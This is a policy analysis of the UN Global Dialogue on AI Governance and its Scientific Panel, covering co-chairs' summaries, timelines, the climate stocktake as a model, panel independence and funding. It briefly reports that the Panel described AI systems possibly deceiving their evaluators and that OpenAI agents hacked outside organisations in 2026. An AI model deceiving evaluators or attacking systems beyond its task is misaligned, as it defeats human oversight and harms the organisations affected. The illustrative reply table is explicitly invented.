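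### What each kind of record commits people to

| Record | Who settles the wording | Whom it commits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Each speaker | Speakers, to their own words | Few people will read it |
| Co-chairs' summary | The two chairs | Nobody | Any government can disown it |
| Negotiated text | All the governments taking part | Those governments, politically or, if they ratify a treaty, legally | One objector can weaken a sentence |
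| Table of responses | Each body, for its own row | Each body, to its own answer | It contains no common position, and bodies can leave their row empty |

Transcripts are most useful for checking the other records. The United Nations transcripts from Geneva are machine-generated and unofficial, so a minister could dispute a quotation from them. The written statements do not have this problem.

Chairs who write a summary can include a point that governments would have removed from a negotiated text. The co-facilitators of the Structured Expert Dialogue on climate used this freedom when they rejected the idea that 2°C of warming was safe.

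A negotiated text is better than a table of responses when governments want a shared definition of an AI incident, because the definition only works if they all adopt the same one. If the question is what each government will do about a finding, a table is better, because a common text tends to hide which governments are ready to act.

### The co-chairs' summary of September 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Dialogue and wrote an 18-page summary of it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's digital technology office lists in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

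- AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging effects on societies, and countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
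- Governing AI takes cooperation among governments, companies and others, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few, if any, governments would publicly disagree with any of these four. None names an actor or a date, and none cites a finding of the UN Panel.

The second area comes closest to the Panel's work. According to a United Nations transcript, a co-chair of one of the thematic sessions repeated the Panel's figure of 118 countries missing from the major discussions on AI governance. But developing countries had complained about the concentration of computing power and expertise long before the Panel existed. The co-chairs could have reached the same conclusion without reading the Panel's report, and without a footnote, readers can't tell whether they used it.

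The Panel's safety findings are almost absent from the four areas. The Panel had reported that companies largely design the tests for their own models, and had described how AI systems might deceive their evaluators. The co-chairs' list mentions risks only in general terms, as something to weigh against opportunities. In this respect, the list is closer to governments' priorities than to those of most other groups, which had put safety first in the consultations.

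López and Tammsaar, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This disagreement is broad, covering what to govern, what to do first and which institutions should do it.

The governments' statements show that some of the agreement is limited. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, or the G77 and China. The EU and Australia referred to them explicitly, as did Uruguay in its own statement, though not in the one it gave for the G77.

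A government's silence on human rights is weak evidence that it opposed the subject. All these governments had let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325, which names human rights as a subject of the Dialogue, without a vote. Speakers also had to leave things out of a three-minute speech. Still, the co-chairs' third area probably describes what governments would not object to rather than what they came to Geneva to ask for.

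According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, several civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" in the summary, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas contain no bans, and the co-chairs could hardly have presented one as common ground when governments had not agreed on it. But chairs can record such a request under the names of those who made it, which would give governments a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

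### How a planned resolution became "common understandings"

Negotiators originally considered a much firmer result for the second Dialogue. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft of what became resolution 79/325, provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The next draft, of 17 July, replaced this with a negotiated declaration that companies, civil society and others could also endorse.

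In the text it adopted in August, the UN General Assembly asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* reports that the idea of a resolution on AI governance had been contentious.

Nobody has defined "common understandings", so the result could be a page of shared priorities or a detailed text with definitions and dates. Either should count for more than the 2026 summary, because governments have to agree to it. Companies and unions can contribute to the consultations, but since the last change the resolution no longer invites them to endorse the result.

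The President of the General Assembly appointed the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. This left them about 28 weeks before the Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May 2027, and roughly four more months before the Compact review in September. The United Nations says the Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue.

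The resolution does not require governments to agree by May, so the co-chairs could bring a draft to New York, hear what the Panel and other groups think of it, and finish it over the summer. If governments settled the text in April, they could not take account of a report that came out shortly before the meeting.

Some governments will resist a strong text. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Interest in AI has grown faster than agreement on what the UN should do about it.

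How governments use the common understandings also depends on the breadth of the Compact review. The President of the General Assembly will appoint two co-facilitators to run the review (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*). A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. A broader one would also look at arrangements outside the Compact, such as the OECD's principles and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other members founded in July 2026.

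The Compact supports the wider reading because it commits governments to assess progress and to identify "emerging opportunities and challenges". AI agents that hack outside organisations, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, are surely an emerging challenge.

### Proposals for using the Panel's work

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, wants the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a scientific "compass". The metaphor is reasonable but does not specify how anyone should act on a given finding.

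The centre had been more specific in January. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results over the first two Dialogues:

- a global framework for evaluating the most capable AI models, developed with the Panel
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a framework for capacity and access
- guidelines for the use of AI by public authorities
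- a mechanism to make different countries' rules work together
- a paper on how the various institutions could fit together

The centre also warned against two days of scripted national statements, which is roughly what the Geneva plenary became. Six results are too many for the time left. The evaluation framework would also need care, because the Panel may not prescribe policy. The Panel could explain which tests give reliable results and leave governments to decide which to require.

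Two narrower subjects look more promising. One is the protection of children. López and Tammsaar especially emphasized it in their third area, Luxembourg's prime minister cited the Panel when discussing it in Geneva, and the Panel already plans to work on child safety. If the Panel published a thematic brief early in 2027, the co-chairs could ask governments which harms in the brief they want to address together.

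The other is a shared definition of AI incidents. Bengio asked the September Security Council meeting for such a definition and a common reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called there for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In Geneva, a speaker in a thematic session had already listed incident reporting among the areas that need "minimum practical compatibility" between countries, according to the United Nations transcript.

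The United States and China have made their own narrow deal on AI incidents. This suggests that even governments that reject global governance may accept cooperation on incidents, though they may prefer to keep it between themselves. A common definition of an incident would also make the Panel's work easier, because the Panel could then add up incidents from different countries.

Schoemaker proposes that governments follow up by reviewing each other, as they already do for human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. Roughly every five years, other governments question each member state about its record and make recommendations. The state then says which it supports and which it only "notes", a polite way of declining them. At the next review, the other governments can ask what it has done.

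This is quite close to a structured response, and diplomats already know how it works. Its well-known weaknesses are that governments tend to be gentle with their allies and can accept vague recommendations without consequence. Schoemaker argues that such reviews have changed how states behave, but gives no measure of how much. Schoemaker also works for the UN's university, which would probably be involved if the UN's role grew. An AI version could reduce leniency toward allies by basing the questions on the Panel's findings instead of on what other governments choose to raise.

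### The first global stocktake on climate change

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires governments to assess their collective progress every five years. The first assessment, called the global stocktake, ran from late 2021 to December 2023. Its designers separated the technical discussion from the political one.

Governments, UN bodies and other organisations sent in information. Delegates and experts then discussed it in a technical dialogue, which met in Bonn in June 2022, in Sharm el-Sheikh that November and in Bonn again in June 2023. Much of the discussion took place at round tables and in small groups. Two co-facilitators, Harald Winkler of South Africa and Farhan Akhtar of the United States, wrote a synthesis report with 17 key findings. Governments did not negotiate its wording. The co-facilitators published the report on 8 September 2023, twelve weeks before the climate conference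 in Dubai where governments would negotiate a decision.

Two of the IPCC's figures can be traced through to the governments' decision. In April 2022, the IPCC reported that in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030, the middle of a range from 34% to 60%. In March 2023, it added a corresponding figure of 60% by 2035. Winkler and Akhtar included both central figures in one of their key findings. In Dubai, governments formally recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cuts of 43% and 60%, but their decision left out the ranges.

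But negotiators weakened the advice on how to make these cuts. The synthesis report called for "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels", meaning those burned without capturing most of the carbon. On 11 December, the conference presidency issued a draft that listed cutting fossil fuel use and production only as one of the things countries "could" do. Many delegations protested, and on 13 December governments adopted a decision that called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", each in its own way. Because the synthesis report had been public since September, anyone could compare it with the decision and see what the negotiators had changed.

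Keeping the science separate from the politics did not guarantee that the decision would be adopted fairly. Small island states complained that they had not been in the room when the conference president declared it adopted.

The Paris Agreement's rules also require each country to explain in its next national climate plan how the stocktake informed that plan. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for these plans. That November, the UN climate secretariat calculated that the new plans would bring global emissions in 2035 about 12% below their 2019 level.

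So governments accepted a scientific finding, wrote it into a decision by consensus and had to explain how they had used it, but they still planned only about a fifth of the cut that the finding implied.

Events outside the stocktake strongly influenced even the more ambitious parts of the decision. Governments agreed in Dubai to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, but G20 leaders had already backed this goal in September, the day after the synthesis report came out. They had clearly negotiated their text before they could have read the report. The stocktake probably did more to establish shared figures than to persuade anyone to expand renewable energy.

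The most useful feature for the AI co-chairs to copy is the separate technical report before the negotiations. Williams and Cha could ask the Panel for two pages listing the findings that bear on the draft common understandings and how certain each one is, and publish them next to the draft. Readers would then notice if governments later dropped a point.

The comparison has limits. Climate negotiators had two years for the stocktake, and a treaty required them to hold it. They also had a single quantity, emissions, that scientists can measure and governments can set targets for. AI has no such quantity, so governments may have to respond to findings one at a time.

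### One finding and three replies: an illustration

This example uses the Panel's actual finding that current research allows no clear conclusion about AI's effect on the labour market as a whole. The replies in the table are invented to show how three very different organisations could answer the finding in the same form.

| | A labour ministry | An AI developer | A service workers' union |
|---|---|---|---|
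| Accept or reject | Accept | Accept in part | Reject |
| Reason | National statistics do not show which employers use AI | Its usage data could help, but it has promised customers confidentiality | Members in call centres report job losses after employers introduced chatbots |
| Action | Add questions on AI to the yearly business survey and link the answers to payroll records | Give the statistical office monthly usage figures by occupation, without customer names | Survey 5,000 members about changes in jobs and hours, and publish the method and results |
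| Date | First results by 31 August 2027 | Monthly from 1 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Indicator | Share of surveyed firms with linked payroll records, with a target of 80% | Number of monthly files delivered on time | Response rate, and publication of the anonymous data |

The union's rejection is the most informative reply. The Panel's finding concerns the whole labour market, while the union's evidence is about call centres. Both can be right, because jobs can disappear in one occupation while total employment stays steady. The Panel could point this out in a sentence, and the union might then change its answer to "accept in part" and ask for a separate finding on customer service. In a plenary, the two sides would probably have left thinking they disagreed.

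The developer's reply raises the question of how much confidentiality its customers need, which more research can't answer. The ministry could ask whether figures grouped by region or firm size would still protect customers' confidentiality. The request is realistic, since Anthropic already publishes data on how people in different occupations use its models.

It is easy to write "accept", so the last two rows of the table are the most useful to read first. If the ministry had promised to "promote the responsible adoption of AI", nobody could say in September whether it had done so. Because the promise has a date and an indicator, a journalist can find out with one phone call. The indicators measure whether each body has done what it promised, not whether workers are better off. Finding out whether workers are better off would take much longer, and the promised data are meant to help with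 that.

Each organisation would need only one column, and a government with few staff could answer one finding and skip the others. It should be able to write "no capacity to reply", which is more honest than a vague promise and would show donors where help is needed.

### Counting back from 3 May 2027

The replies are useful in New York only if they arrive early enough for delegates to read them. This calendar allows a month to choose the findings, 90 days to reply, and a month to read the replies. US law also gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply.

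| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2026 | The co-chairs ask the Panel to choose up to five findings from its preliminary report and suggest who should answer each one |
| 5 January 2027 | The UN sends out the findings with a blank table |
| 5 April | Replies are due |
| 19 April | The UN publishes all the replies together, and lists the bodies that have not answered |
| 3 May | The Dialogue opens, and the co-chairs use the main disagreements as questions for its sessions |
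| 1 September | Each body reports whether it has done what it promised, in time for the Compact review |

The calendar has no spare time, and as of early December it would have to start within days. If the co-chairs need until 4 February to choose the findings, 60 days remain for replies. That is short for a ministry that has to consult others, so the co-chairs should then ask about one or two findings instead of five. Cutting the two weeks between publication and the Dialogue would be a worse way to save time, because delegates would again arrive with speeches they wrote before seeing the material.

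The Panel's first full report needs a second round. If it came out on 5 April, replies would be due 90 days later, on 4 July, two months after the Dialogue in New York. If the Panel published only five days before the Dialogue, as it did in 2026, replies would be due on 27 July. Either way, they would come too late for the Dialogue but could still reach governments before the September review. The co-chairs could therefore devote part of the Dialogue to replies on the old findings and part to questions about the new ones.

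The September date also matters to the Panel, because the General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel continues. Delegates will want to know whether anyone has used the Panel's findings. The ministry's linked payroll records, if they exist by then, would be better evidence of that than the number of people who came to New York.

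## What these exchanges need: independence, time, money and participation

Even a well-designed round of findings and replies can fail if a government does not reply, either because it distrusts the scientists or because nobody in the ministry understands the findings.

### Independence from companies and governments

Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The UN General Assembly resolution requires members to keep these disclosures up to date and bars UN employees from membership. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Ressa told the Assembly in June that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and gives its support staff limited roles.

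These rules allow ties to industry as long as members declare them. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, but does not count those at companies in other countries. He notes that some of these American companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. All four members would probably be ineligible for the EU's scientific panel, which excludes employees of AI providers.

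Excluding them would lose useful knowledge, because people who build large AI systems know things that academics rarely see. Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell whether a member with a stake in cloud computing helped to write the passage on cloud computing. Tucker and colleagues point out that the *Preliminary Report* came without declarations of individual members' interests.

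The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to have both public forms and a committee, with rules on when members must step aside. The committee is probably more important, because a public form can reveal that a member owns shares in a company, but someone still has to keep that member from drafting the passage about it.

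They also object to some of the Panel's evidence. The Panel warns that developers test their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. It can hardly avoid using these sources while outsiders have so little data, but it could state next to each figure who measured it.

The critics have connections of their own, which they and their publisher disclose. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the website that ran the article has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the Panel's donors. These disclosures are only a few sentences long, but they let readers take the connections into account. The Panel could publish similar disclosures for its members.

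Independence from governments is harder to arrange, because the Panel also needs governments to accept its work. Oweke notes that in the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 does not specify how the UN Panel should set these rules. The Panel could publish a draft, give governments a month to comment and then decide for itself. Governments would then have seen the rules before they had a reason to complain about a finding.

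Governments also wanted the Panel to have some distance from the UN. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that member states did not want to give the Panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, ODET. But ODET coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Tucker and colleagues still want a firmer separation, because ODET has its own policy goals.

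### A sevenfold change between two meetings

The evidence gap is hard to close because researchers usually cannot measure an AI system's effects until people are using it. A study then takes months or years, by which time the developer has often replaced the system. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel's report would not contain all the evidence governments wanted, because some of it did not exist yet.

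International bodies add a further delay. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) covers research that these bodies cited between 2015 and 2023. In most fields, papers were first cited in a policy document an average of one to two years after publication. Delays were much shorter for everyone in Covid-19 research, so institutions can move faster in an emergency.

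In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of the mainly software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and a task counts as completed if the system succeeds half the time. The second Global Dialogue opens ten months after the first, which allows for about 2.8 doublings, or a roughly sevenfold increase. If the trend holds and the best systems could complete a four-hour task when delegates met in Geneva, they will complete a task of about 28 hours by the time delegates meet in New York.

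The table also shows the growth for longer delays and for the doubling times of four and seven months that the UN Panel cited in July.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, from the first Dialogue to the second | 7 times | 6 times | 3 times |
| 12 months, from the newest figures in the *Preliminary Report* to the second Dialogue | 10 times | 8 times | 3 times |
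| 18 months, a typical wait between a paper's publication and its first citation in a policy document | 32 times | 23 times | 6 times |

The trend may slow down or speed up, and a system that can complete tasks seven times as long is not necessarily seven times as useful or dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a year-old capability score is a poor basis for a decision.

Other findings last longer. For example, the number of countries without technical staff will not change much by May. The Panel could give each finding a date after which readers should look for newer evidence, perhaps three months away for a test score and two years away for a finding about institutions.

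The Panel can also publish faster. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full cycle of reports and the biodiversity panel takes three, partly because many people review the drafts. The UN Panel can publish thematic briefs at any time, but Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford during the negotiations over the Panel, suggested that a working group publish an urgent report as a preliminary draft as soon as the group approved it, then issue a final version after consulting the main committee of experts. But journalists would quote the draft, and few people would read the correction.

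That risk is acceptable when a mistaken warning is easy to undo. If a brief leads a health ministry to check its hospitals for a new kind of cyberattack, and the attack turns out to be much harder to carry out than the scientists thought, the ministry has lost a few weeks of work. But if a brief might lead governments to ban a medical tool for years, the Panel should wait for a full review, because patients could suffer from a mistake.

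The two institutions may not last long either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July discussion noted that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution is less clear, since it says the Dialogue will meet "annually" but names occasions only for 2026 and 2027. A ministry may hesitate to train staff to respond to findings if it doubts it will be asked to do so again in 2028.

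### Whose research reaches international bodies

Asatani and colleagues also looked at who gets cited by linking a database of policy documents to one of scientific papers. They identified 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited. Such organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015.

In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62% of the cited authors, wrote 30% of the cited work. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the cited authors wrote the same share, and the leading authors did not form a close network of collaborators.

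Asatani and colleagues matched 2,450 climate papers by these influential scientists with papers by other teams that had very similar abstracts. Policy documents cited 50% of the first group and 28% of the second. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap, and 97 of the 258 influential climate modellers had indeed written for the IPCC. But papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality, and the influential scientists may have done better studies. That could also be why the IPCC chose them as authors.

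If relationships do matter, the UN Panel could become a meeting place that helps AI research reach governments faster, as the IPCC does for climate research. But it could also narrow the range of research that governments read. The UN, the World Bank and the WHO tend to cite papers first and smaller organisations follow, so a study that the Panel overlooks may go unnoticed in many other places.

Past citations also explain much of the difference between countries. China, Japan and South Korea get fewer policy citations than their research output would suggest, largely because they have few scientists whom international bodies already cite often. African researchers are at an even greater disadvantage. Only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts. In June, Indonesia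 asked the Panel to work with more researchers from developing countries and to add regional case studies, which would help.

Citations are a rough measure of influence, because an official may cite a paper to support a decision the minister has already made, and a phone call that changes the minister's mind leaves no citation. The study therefore shows which research international bodies notice, but not whether it changed their decisions.

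### Who pays, and who can ask

The General Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue many tasks but no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. According to the UN's record of the February *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African reporter asked Guterres how the UN could support a new panel when it expected to run out of money in July, the month of the Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be ways to fund a purpose of global interest, and that member states had to pay their dues.

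The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund made its work possible. The resolution calls for contributions to be public, but the Panel lists its donors without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel that warns about AI being concentrated in a few rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, and they recommend pooling contributions so that nobody can link one donor's money to one report.

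The sums need not be large. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, because the three days in Madrid had made the first report possible. If travel and hotels cost $5,000 per member, a meeting of all 40 would cost $200,000. The members' time is harder to replace. Ressa said they had all spent far more time than they expected. Members with a teaching job or a company to run might not keep that up for three years.

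The secretariat is also small. Apart from editors and rapporteurs, the *Preliminary Report* lists nine people, all from ODET, who coordinate the work, raise money, organise meetings and handle communications. None of them is assigned to find out what governments do with the findings. If the Panel wants replies from governments, it will need at least one person to follow up with them.

Governments also need staff who can question the Panel's findings, or they have to accept them all on trust. One such finding is that task lengths double every four to seven months. An engineer might notice that the tests cover only certain kinds of software work. A statistician would ask how often a system has to succeed, and an official who buys software for the tax office would want to know how long the tasks can be if it must succeed 99 times out of 100. One diplomat is unlikely to think of all this, but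 these three could prepare the questions in an afternoon without leaving their capital.

Countries can ask some useful questions without a laboratory. In June, Ethiopia asked the co-chairs which gaps in method the Panel had encountered and how it had dealt with them. This was one of the best questions of the session, though the co-chairs did not get to it. Checking the answers is harder. Uganda said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI, and Morocco observed that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it.

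Britain wanted capacity-building to concentrate on expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools, rather than on infrastructure alone. That is the right emphasis for these exchanges, because a few trained people with ordinary access to an existing model can test how well it answers medical questions in the national language. They don't need the data centre required to train a large model. Donors to the Dialogue have mostly focused on travel, which helps a delegate attend but does not support the colleagues who should help prepare the questions.

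### The United States and China

The United States let the resolution that created the Panel pass without a vote in August 2025, but objected six months later when the Assembly appointed the members. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," the American representative said, arguing that authoritarian governments might influence them. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way", according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

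The Panel cannot set rules or even recommend them, so governments cede no authority to it. But a government that dislikes global rules may reasonably expect others to use the Panel's findings to argue for such rules. On transparency, Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Publishing the reviewers' reasons and the members' interests would answer part of the complaint.

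Two American scientists are members of the Panel, the most that the resolution allows from any country, and China also has two members. But the American government has limited its involvement. Nobody spoke for it at the June session in New York. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The government seems to prefer groups that it leads. Days before the Geneva meeting, it held a summit in Washington on AI supply chains, where 34 other countries joined it in a statement in favour of growth.

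China wants the UN to lead. Its delegate told the Assembly that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" and asked for cooperation on capacity-building and more open-source technology. China also plans to host the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In Geneva, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing AI models.

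This support has required little of China so far. In a June statement, China praised the Panel's independence but offered no test results from Chinese developers. The Panel would learn more about China's commitment by asking both countries' companies for the same data than from further statements. American absence also tends to confirm American fears by leaving China with more influence over what the UN does.

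An exchange can achieve a fair amount without the American government. Countries make most of their own decisions about how to use AI in schools, hospitals and public offices. American companies also talk to other governments directly. In July, executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined presidents and UN officials on a new commission, set up with the UN's telecommunications agency, to expand access to AI. The Panel could put its questions to the same companies.

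A dialogue without the United States can do much less about how companies develop the most powerful models. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give their government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Other governments have no claim to what the US government learns. That same month, the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days. Governments whose agencies relied on those models could only wait or find a substitute. Such a dialogue can help countries prepare for American decisions like these, but it has little chance of changing them.

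### Do the talks replace decisions?

A sceptic could say that governments hold these meetings to avoid deciding anything. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials could attend a G7 summit in France, the Global Dialogue and two other UN gatherings in Geneva, and a world conference in Shanghai. Each produced speeches or declarations, but there was little continuity even within the G7. Its ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework for AI companies in May, but its leaders did not mention the framework in their June texts. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants found the Geneva discussion abstract, while others saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance.

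The usual reply is that governments must agree on what a problem is before they can agree on what to do about it. Diplomats and experts at the United Nations Foundation meeting in February expected the Dialogue to build trust and a shared understanding first, not to deliver final answers at once. But they also said its credibility would depend on concrete results, even small ones.

Climate policy gives some support to both sides. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later, so shared findings came before the agreement. But governments have met nearly every year since 1995, and global emissions have risen for most of that time.

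The talks on AI have not stopped governments that were able and willing to act. The EU began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models less than a month after the Geneva meeting, and California's law was already in force. The concern that talks delay action is stronger for decisions that many countries would have to take together, such as limits on self-improving AI, because governments can defer a proposal to the next Dialogue to avoid rejecting it openly.

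The co-chairs could make this harder by asking any government that wants to postpone such a proposal what evidence it is waiting for. If the government names a study that would settle the matter, the Panel can report once that study appears. If it can't name one, the disagreement is probably about cost or power, which another scientific report will not resolve.
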